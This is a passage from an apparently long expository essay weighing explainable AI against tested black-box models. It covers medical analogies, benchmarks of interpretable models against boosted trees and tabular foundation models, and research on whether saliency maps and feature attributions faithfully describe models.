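That one study doesn't show that looking inside models is useless, but many philosophers and medical researchers have other reasons to doubt that people need to understand a model before using it. They think people should justify using a model with evidence that it works, and that an explanation is often a poor substitute for that evidence. The evidence they have in mind includes not just a single held-out score but also tests on new populations, trials in which real users make real decisions, and monitoring after release.

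### The precedent of medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. Afroogh and colleagues give acetaminophen (paracetamol) as another example, since researchers understand its mechanism only in part. Doctors rely on these drugs because patients who take them get better.

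Some medical treatments have also been based on explanations that were convincing but wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more people taking the supplements got cancer, and more died, than in the control group.

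On this argument, regulators should treat a model like a drug. They would approve it for a specific task, after its developers had tested it on several data sets and compared it with standard care in a trial that measured patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy as medical practice changed.

Insisting on a readable model could lead to more deaths if that model were less accurate. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 people screened have cancer, and a black box finds 95 of them while a readable model finds 90. Choosing the readable model means missing five more cancers. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports the charge that such a preference may be a "lethal prejudice", but defends interpretability against it.

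Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that regulators don't have to choose, because they can demand both a thorough trial and an explanation. They also point out that trials are expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients and quickly go out of date. A trial result applies to a hospital only if the trial's patients resemble the hospital's own and the trial measured the outcome that matters there. An explanation can help the hospital judge whether the result applies. For example, a hospital that learns a model relies on the type of scanner knows to retest the model before using it with different scanners.

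Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. An algorithm can also stay the same while the world changes. They imagine one that learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes, and the algorithm starts to recommend unnecessary surgery. But they add that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment, so their example is partly an argument for more testing. The explanation would help the hospital know when to run the new trial.

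Cinà and colleagues also suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before paying for a trial. Doing this strictly could exclude good models, because medicine has accepted false theories before. When radical mastectomy was standard, doctors might have rejected a model that correctly recommended less surgery. It is safer to use plausibility to decide which models to test first.

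### Reliability without transparency

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends relying on tested black boxes with a philosophical argument called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor can justifiably believe a program's result if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. The paper's example is a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses.

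A short run of correct doses isn't enough, because it could be luck. A program that guesses between two doses has a 1 in 16 chance of being right for four patients in a row. Its chance of being right for the fifth is still only 50%, while a program that is usually right might have a 95% chance. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for signs that the process itself is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
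- Robustness analysis. Researchers check whether a result comes from the core of the model or from a poor simplification in it.
- Track record. People look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists judge the results, and do so locally, since the same system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't overcome opacity. A doctor who looks at a heatmap from an explanation program has to trust that program, which may be as opaque as the model it explains. But if testing can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic program, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation program, as long as someone can test the explanations. The argument also doesn't apply to a rule list, which needs no second program to explain it. Véliz and colleagues notice that Durán and Jongsma say their theory does not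 require transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. An algorithm might correctly detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma think doctors need to understand these options, but not the algorithm.

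Véliz and colleagues answer that a recommendation can hide value judgements. A program that recommends chemotherapy may have traded a patient's comfort for a longer life, and she can't object if she doesn't know about the trade-off. Durán and Jongsma suggest that the program list several treatments with their risks. The patient could then choose between them, although the order of the list could still reflect the hidden trade-off.

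### Other ways to reach the same aims

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. When they call the problem a lack of interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook others. A hospital that wants to know whether a model works for older patients can test it on those patients.

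Krishnan also argues that explaining how a model reached an answer does not justify the answer. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the same title, quotes her comparison with someone who is asked for a reason and describes "how their neurons are firing". This objection is strong against accounts of a neural network's internal steps, but weaker against a readable loan model, where the cause of a rejection, such as four missed payments, may also be a good reason for it.

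Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI* (2026), distinguish motivating reasons, which led someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They argue that explanations need motivating reasons but can't supply them, whereas a justification needs only normative reasons. A justifiable model can therefore deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. The bank would have to justify the model as a whole, though. The postcode model's rejection of someone with many unpaid bills is easy to defend, but the model would also reject a neighbour who always pays on time.

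Krishnan's argument works best for aims that people can state and measure. It doesn't help with aims they forgot to specify, and Doshi-Velez and Kim base their case for interpretability on those. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan accepts that she has not made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

### Explanations for individual patients

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) think that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to achieve what many people hoped explanations would do in healthcare: lead health workers to trust AI, show them how it reaches decisions and reduce bias. As Cinà and colleagues report the argument, users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for one patient, so they fall back on intuition. Afroogh and colleagues describe a radiologist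 who has found a breast lesion and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A saliency map that highlights the lesion only shows her what she has already found.

This criticism does not rule out explanations that help people check a system as a whole. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

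Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mainly concerns images, where nobody knows whether the model detected a kidney in the highlighted area or something else. Health records contain inputs with clear meanings, such as glucose level. If an explanation shows that a model treated a worrying lab result as harmless, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt the prediction. This is an advantage over a heatmap, provided the explanation describes the model accurately.

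### The comparison with people

Durán and Jongsma cite an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that medical AI should not have to meet a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers, whose decisions nobody can effectively inspect either. Patients and courts generally accept the reasons people give afterwards, but those reasons can be false. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or the lighting, when the real cause was which hand they favour.

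People can answer follow-up questions about their decisions. A loan officer can say whether she considered an applicant's new job. She can also recognise an unusual case and change her practice after a complaint. A bank can test a model by changing only the applicant's postcode and running it again. The result may be better evidence than the officer's memory of her own reasoning, but it can't show whether the model should have considered something that was never among its inputs.

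The comparison with people is less convincing when someone has to repair the system. *Not being able to say why you see a 2* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, argues that people's inability to explain how they recognise a digit doesn't excuse an uninterpretable model. Engineers need some interpretability to debug a model, especially when the data has changed and they have to fix the model quickly. A faulty model also repeats the same mistake in every branch of a bank, whereas the bank's officers would probably make different ones.

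Treating machines like people might also mean accepting simplified explanations from them instead of none. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli thinks explainable AI is broadly right to put intelligibility ahead of completeness.

### Afroogh's diagnosis and proposal

In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues, a group of 49 that includes Ghassemi, combined many of these arguments. Their target is post hoc explanation of complex models, where the purpose is to give users the right amount of trust. They list 13 faults. Four are symptoms that they draw from earlier experiments: explanations often fail to adjust trust correctly, help developers more than the intended users, sometimes backfire, and do least for people with little technical knowledge. They trace these symptoms to nine deeper faults:

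| Type | Faults |
|---|---|
| Paradoxes | Faithful explanations are too complicated to follow, and simple ones are unfaithful; an explanation model is either unnecessary or needs explaining itself |
| Confusions | Mixing up levels of explanation, such as a model's algorithm and human-style reasoning; treating correlations as causes |
| False assumptions | Trust needs an account of the algorithm; AI reasons as people do; knowledge comes mainly from computation; AI can form reliable knowledge without experts; explanations correct users' trust |

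Afroogh and colleagues' second paradox extends their argument that a completely explained model was never a black box. If the explanation model is incomplete, they say, people need another model to explain how it relates to the black box, then another, without end. This doesn't follow, because an engineer can compare the explanation model's predictions directly with the black box's outputs. Ribeiro's explanation was incomplete, but it was enough to expose a faulty classifier. The evidence about users is a better reason to doubt explanations than this logical argument.

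Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanations with expert verification of what AI systems do. Panels of specialists would set criteria for their own field, test systems against them, certify performance under controlled conditions and keep records of accuracy in different settings. Other experts could challenge the results. The public would rely on certified systems in the way that patients rely on prescriptions because they trust the doctor and the pharmacist. For systems in which several AI agents choose their own tools, the proposal adds tamper-resistant logs, as well as rules that software enforces while the agents run.

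Verification is easy when the truth soon becomes known, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis. It is harder when a model predicts something decades away or detects patterns that no expert can. An expert could check each output by redoing the work, but then the model saves little time, and an answer that comes with reasons is often easier to check. Afroogh and colleagues also acknowledge that experts have biases, that reviews could delay useful systems, and that powerful interests could capture the panels.

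They favour simple, readable models where those perform adequately, and they support research into how networks work internally when it helps developers find faults or steer a model's behaviour. They would also keep tools such as LIME and SHAP for developers, as long as nobody presents the results as explanations of the world. Their position is closer to Rudin's than the phrase "beyond explainable AI" suggests.

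### When testing is enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim say an explanation is unnecessary under either of two conditions. The first is that unacceptable results have no significant consequences, as when a machine misreads a postal code and a letter arrives late. The second is that people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust its decisions even though it isn't perfect. Their examples are postal code sorting, ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance systems. Because a collision is serious, the aircraft example must meet the second condition.

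The amount of validation a model needs depends on how rare and how serious its failures are. If a model makes no serious errors in n independent cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Finding no serious errors in 3,000 cases therefore makes a rate above 1 in 1,000 unlikely, but it is little evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Showing that would take about 300,000 cases without a serious error, all from the conditions in which people will use the model.

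The bank's postcode model meets neither condition in the second city. A wrongly rejected applicant may lose a home, and nobody has validated the model there. The bank would also struggle to validate it from ordinary records, because they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Evidence that could decide the dispute

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or to help doctors and machines decide well together. Researchers could measure both outcomes.

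For decisions that doctors make with a model's help, a trial could randomly assign hospitals to use a black box without explanations, the same black box with explanations, or a readable model, and then compare patient outcomes. If patients did equally well with and without the explanations, doctors would have little reason to look at them. If patients did best with the readable model, its defenders would no longer need to argue that a loss of accuracy is worth accepting.

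For new settings, researchers could plant faults in a set of models and ask teams of developers to find them before release. Half the teams could only run tests, while the others could also use explanations or read the model. No team would know what kind of fault to expect, since the case for interpretability depends largely on problems that nobody thought to test for. If the teams limited to testing found as many faults as the others in the same time, that case would be much weaker.

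## Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

People who say that interpretability reduces accuracy may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that the trade-off is necessary, so a more interpretable model is always less accurate. The two weaker claims are that the trade-off is common, and that it depends on the data.

Suppose a bank is choosing from a large family of models, some of which are interpretable. Across all future applicants, the best model in the family must be at least as accurate as the best interpretable one, because the interpretable one is also in the family, but the two may tie. The bank also can't know which model is best, because it can only train on limited data. A flexible model may fit chance patterns in that data and do worse on new applicants than a simple one. A trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is therefore possible but not necessary, and experiments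 are needed to measure its size.

According to the survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), more complex models can be more accurate only if the pattern to be learned is complex and the data are plentiful and cover the range of each input well.

### DARPA's chart

DARPA's 2016 programme announcement included a chart that many people have taken as a picture of the trade-off. It places model types along a smooth curve, with deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the other. Rudin calls the chart fictional because it uses no data and its axes have no units. She also doubts that anyone could produce such a chart fairly, since comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would mostly measure 34 years of progress.

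Rudin's criticism shows that the chart is not evidence, but the pattern it depicts could still be right. She also complains that belief in the trade-off keeps researchers from trying to build an interpretable model, so nobody finds out whether one would have been as accurate.

### The Rashomon set

The main theoretical argument against a general trade-off starts from the fact that very different models often score about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set in a way that amounts to

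R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the family of models considered, L(f) is the loss of model f, f* is the best model in F, and ε is the tolerance. If loss is the share of cases a model gets wrong, and the best model gets 28% wrong, then with an ε of one percentage point the set contains every model in F that gets at most 29% wrong.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. They assume that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ, where distance measures how differently two models behave. They then fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible into the Rashomon set. Each ball must contain a simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as balls.

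For example, suppose every point on a number line is a model and every whole number is a simple model, so that no model is more than 0.5 from a simple one. If the good models fill a stretch of length 6, at least six of them are simple, but a stretch of length 0.2 may contain no simple model.

So the good models have to be spread out as well as numerous, because a million slight variants of one complicated network would fit inside a single small ball. The argument also works only if δ is small, and δ grows as the definition of "simple" gets stricter. Small decision trees can approximate larger trees fairly closely, but lists of three rules can't approximate most models.

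The choice of F matters too, because f* is just the best model in that family. If F contains only small trees, a large Rashomon set means that many small trees are about as good as the best small tree, but a neural network could still beat all of them. A large Rashomon set is therefore evidence about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only if F includes the black boxes.

### Why noise helps simple models

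Rudin and colleagues think that large Rashomon sets are common partly because many outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records end up differently. Nobody can predict from a loan application that a borrower will fall ill. Drawing on earlier work led by Lesia Semenova, they describe four steps from noise to simple models:

1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample of data to another.
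2. The gap between performance on training data and on new data therefore widens, so complex models overfit more easily.
3. The developer notices this in testing and switches to a simpler family of models.
4. In the simpler family, a larger fraction of the models come close to the best one.

They expect simple models to predict re-arrest, loan default and many medical outcomes well, but they accept that the argument fails when a complicated function produces the outcomes with no noise. Anyone who tries to imitate a black box faces this problem, because its outputs contain no noise. A small tree may therefore predict who repays as well as a neural network does, even if no small tree can reproduce the network's outputs.

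The amount of data also matters. Developers have more reason to use simple models when they have too few cases to average out the noise. A lender with ten million past loans could reliably detect fine distinctions that it could not tell from chance with ten thousand.

### One credit data set

Rudin and colleagues illustrate the effect with data that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, released for a 2018 competition on explaining black boxes. They say that the organisers believed no accurate interpretable model existed for it. Each model used up to 23 facts about a person's credit history to predict default:

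| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

The additive risk model, which is interpretable, scored highest, but accuracy varied by about two points between test samples, so the result is effectively a tie. A single decision tree with seven outcomes also reached about 72% accuracy. The models relied on different information. When the researchers scrambled one measure of the share of available credit people were using, logistic regression's loss rose by 23%, while the additive risk model's loss barely changed.

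### Benchmarks across many data sets

One data set can't show whether interpretable models usually lose accuracy. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off". This suggests that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, though they could still be slightly less accurate on most data sets.

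*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review of published comparisons on real-world tabular data, found no statistically significant average difference between the two. But the networks were mostly basic, and the review found few comparisons with newer designs. Laub and colleagues report that their additive network for insurance pricing beat other methods in most tests, but developers often tune their own model more successfully than its rivals.

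Boosted trees are harder for interpretable models to beat. They work like the explainable boosting machine (EBM), except that each small tree can combine many inputs, so people can't plot the result. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested both on 51 data sets they selected by hand from 1,053 candidates. They tried about 200 settings for each model and rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven.

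The tuned EBM scored 1236 and CatBoost, the best of the tuned boosted trees, scored 1475. A gap of 239 points means CatBoost should win on about four data sets in five. The EBM still did better than a tuned random forest (1150), which is a black box, and far better than linear models (882).

These ratings support the claim that a trade-off is usual, at least between these two methods, but they don't show how much accuracy is at stake. For that, the results on individual data sets are more useful:

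| Data set | Measure | Linear | EBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit trouble (150,000 borrowers) | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Good or bad customer | AUC | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.743 |
| Job changes | AUC | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| Food delivery time | Typical error | 8.325 | 7.424 | 7.367 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Typical error | 4.750 | 1.955 | 1.327 |

AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so higher is better. On the credit data, CatBoost would rank about two more of every thousand such pairs correctly than the EBM. On the wing data, the EBM's error was 47% larger than CatBoost's. This fits the argument about noise, since the wing measurements come from physical experiments with only five inputs, while application forms leave out many events in borrowers' lives.

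The choice of interpretable model can matter more than the choice between an interpretable model and a black box. On the credit data, the linear model trails the EBM by 0.024, and the EBM trails CatBoost by 0.002. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, clearly beat linear models. For yes-or-no outcomes, the scores of most methods overlapped heavily. A company that tries only a linear model before buying a black box may be paying for accuracy it could have had from an EBM.

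But an EBM isn't always readable. One of the TabArena data sets has more than 1,700 inputs, which would give a person too many curves to study. Erickson and colleagues tuned the EBM for accuracy, not brevity, so their results measure the accuracy lost by using an additive form. A model short enough for a loan officer to use could lose more.

### Foundation models for tables

Black boxes have improved since these comparisons began. A table foundation model is a neural network, already trained on a huge number of other tables, that takes in a new table of past cases and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. One such model, TabPFNv2, led the TabArena ranking on the 33 smaller data sets it could handle, though some of the benchmark's creators also helped develop the model. On the wing data, TabPFNv2's error was 1.112, and the EBM's error was 76% larger.

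*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 data sets, while XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, averaged 0.828. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047.

Rudin and colleagues expected complex models to have no advantage in predicting loan default, among other areas. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 default data sets. If the two models were equally good and the data sets independent, TabPFN-3 would win on at least 13 about once in 1,100 tries. Boosted trees apparently miss some pattern in credit data. The gains could still be small, and a lender would need to know their size before giving up a readable model. A readable model may also be found that captures the same pattern, but the tie on the FICO data can no longer be treated as representative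 of credit scoring as a whole.

### The New York power grid

Benchmarks hold the data fixed, whereas in practice developers can improve it. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, results from a new programme of manhole inspections, and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining the models. Its most accurate models were small ones whose inputs had clear meanings.

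Rudin concludes that interpretability can increase accuracy. The project is good evidence that cleaning data may matter more than choosing an algorithm, but weaker evidence that the final model has to be readable. A team could use readable models to find errors in the records and then train a black box on the corrected data. Post hoc explanations might have exposed some of the same errors. The evidence also comes from a single project, described by someone who took part in it.

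### Images and language

Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better than older methods on images. The argument from noise is weaker there, because people usually agree about what a photograph shows, and the function that links millions of pixels to "clay-colored sparrow" is extremely complicated. But simple models can also do well without noise if the categories are easy to tell apart. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, because the digits look so different from one another.

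The success of prototype networks shows that a model can be made partly interpretable with little loss of accuracy, but no comparable result exists for a fully interpretable image classifier on difficult photographs.

The evidence suggests that interpretable language models currently lose some accuracy. Steerling-8B scores lower than similar open models, although those models used more computing power, and Steerling-8B is still mostly an ordinary deep network. Nobody has built a fully interpretable model that performs nearly as well as the leading chatbots, so people who need that level of ability have to choose among black boxes.

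### A test for one particular use

A bank that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable loan model needs to compare models on its own data, because averages over other datasets don't show this. Rudin and colleagues recommend first measuring how well black boxes do on the task, then trying to match them with interpretable methods from the 2020s. The bank's black boxes should now include a tabular foundation model as well as boosted trees. The bank should give both kinds of model the same data and tuning effort, and if the interpretable models reveal errors in the records, it should correct them for both.

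Before training starts, the loan officers should decide how long a model they can use, perhaps ten curves or a page of rules, and the bank should decide how much accuracy it would give up. The bank should then test the shortlisted models on later applicants and, if it plans to expand, on applicants from the new city.

The test has to be large enough to detect the difference that matters. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of applicants. With 1,000 applicants, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about two percentage points, so the bank could not distinguish a tie from a loss of one point. About 15,000 applicants would bring the margin down to half a point. If the readable model then turned out to be one point less accurate, the bank could expect about ten more wrong decisions per thousand applicants. It could count how many of those were bad loans and how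 many were refusals of people who would have repaid, and compare them with the mistakes its officers could catch by reading the model.

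## Do explanations describe what the model does?

If the black box does better in the bank's test, the bank will probably also want explanations. Officers can use them to catch mistakes only if the explanations accurately describe the model. Researchers check both fidelity, which is how often an explanation model gives the same output as the black box, and faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects the calculation the black box performs.

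A surrogate can have high fidelity to a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produces them. Suppose a bank's black box uses only income, and approves 95% of applicants from rich districts and rejects 95% of those from poor ones. A surrogate that approves everyone from the rich districts and nobody else will match it for 95% of applicants, although the black box never uses postcodes. The bank could expose the error by swapping rich-district postcodes for poor-district ones on some applications and leaving everything else the same, which would change the surrogate's output but not the black box's.

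Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only the other two. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

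Even perfect fidelity to a model's outputs would not establish how the model calculates them, because two networks can give identical outputs by different steps. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, endorse the rule that a saliency method should produce identical maps for two such networks. The rule is reasonable if the goal is to learn how the output depends on the input, but an explanation of the steps would have to differ between the networks. Methods such as LIME can't provide such an explanation because they use only a model's outputs.

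### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere. If a readable explanation matched the black box on every input, the black box would be unnecessary, a point Fleisher accepts. Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are incorrect, so people can't trust them, and Rudin concludes that people can't trust the black box either.

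The bank can check where the surrogate and the black box disagree by running both on every applicant. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would find the 100 for whom the outputs differ and withhold those explanations. It would also see whether the surrogate's errors fall mostly on one group, such as the self-employed. The explanations for the other 900 are harder to check, because the surrogate may have reached the same output by a different calculation. A bad explanation doesn't make the black box less accurate, but it removes a reason to trust it.

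Rudin's argument also applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. The statement "changing the postcode never changes the decision", like a counterfactual, can be exactly true while leaving out nearly everything else about the model. An incomplete account becomes false only when someone presents it as complete or it leaves out something that would reverse the reader's conclusion.

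*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* adds that a readable model simplifies the world much as a surrogate simplifies a black box, so anyone who accepts readable models should be willing to accept surrogates. But when a bank uses a readable model to decide on loans, the model's rule is the actual reason for a rejection, even if its prediction turns out wrong. A surrogate can also be wrong about the reason for the rejection.

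According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), some critics think any match between a post hoc explanation and a black box's reasoning is due to chance. Experiments can test this claim.

### Replacing the model and keeping the map

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that explains a network should change when the network does. They tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could do no better than guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

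Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps showed no change however many layers the researchers randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in its map after the researchers randomized many layers, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the label, stopped matching the original almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) traces the lasting outline to a step that multiplies the gradient by the image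 itself. It also finds that the conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

Leavitt and Morcos point out that people notice edges and gradient methods tend to highlight them, so the resulting saliency maps look sensible whether or not they reflect what the model does. Rudin shows a photo of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" is almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such a map may correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, but not why those parts indicate a dog rather than a flute.

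Later researchers found faults in the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that most of the original images contained a single centred object. A random network and a trained one might both respond to that object, so similar maps could both be right. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks with a known answer. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test.

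Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise gets close to the best possible score on a standard version of the randomization test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also explain why a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no later layer can respond to it either, so the grass should stay dark on the map. When they blurred the regions that each map marked as important, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients at finding regions that affected the prediction. However, blurring is also an imperfect test, because it produces images unlike those the network trained on.

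Adebayo's basic point still holds that a map can't help anyone debug a network if it would stay the same whatever the network had learned. But the tests can't rank methods, and passing them is weak evidence of faithfulness because noise passes too.

### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

A user can also compare several explanations of one output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared little about the exact numbers, which are on different scales, but expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

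The researchers turned these expectations into measures. Suppose LIME lists income, debt and age as the top three inputs, in that order, and SHAP lists debt, income and postcode. The lists share two of their three inputs, so their feature agreement is 0.67. No input has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0.

They then applied six methods to models trained on several kinds of data:

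- Defendants. For a neural network that used seven facts about each person, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some people.
- News articles. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- Photos. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

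Some of the measures are easier to score well on than others. For the defendants, the researchers compared the top five of seven inputs, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, which fits the idea that complicated models are harder to summarise.

Two explanation methods can give different results without either being wrong, when they measure different things. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns more than £30,000. For an applicant on £60,000, the gradient for income is zero, because earning slightly more or less would not change the decision. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, so it attributes the whole difference to income. This becomes a problem when a bank treats both numbers as "the importance of income".

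Practitioners had no settled way of choosing between methods. In a separate study with 25 participants, 14 reported encountering disagreements between methods in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five described no way of resolving the conflict. Only two mentioned measuring something like fidelity. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* cites such disagreement as a reason to build interpretable neural networks instead. An easier response is to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a method, though this won't help if no method serves that purpose.

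Even a single method can give conflicting explanations when a developer retrains the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of inputs by importance can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and place every input above or below every other. Suppose income and debt ratio carry much the same information. A model trained with one random seed may rely more on income, while a model trained with another may rely more on debt ratio. A ranking that always puts income first is wrong about the second model. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed.

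Some researchers recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The averages give a stable estimate of which features models trained on that data tend to use. But the decision to reject an applicant comes from one particular model, which the averages may misdescribe.

### What an attribution can't tell a user

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can learn from an attribution how the model would respond if one input changed. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

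- Completeness. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data.
- Linearity. If a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, the attribution for each input depends only on that input's own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes cases outside this neighbourhood. Finally, it assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to include, for any model, others that behave the same way near the applicant but differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

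Suppose a user wants to tell whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. Let specificity be the chance of recognising a model in which it raises the score, and sensitivity the chance of recognising one in which it lowers the score, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for any rule based only on the attribution. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

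If income is a model's only input, completeness makes its attribution equal to the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 0.60 when the average is 0.50 gets an attribution of 0.10. Two models could both give her 0.60 and average 0.50 over all applicants, even if the score rises with income around her level in one model and falls in the other. Both would produce the same attribution, so she can't tell from it whether a pay rise would help.

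Because the theorem concerns the worst case, real models could be easier to explain. The researchers so trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing an input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results are stronger evidence against using SHAP for advice than the theorem alone, although the networks trained on tabular data were small.

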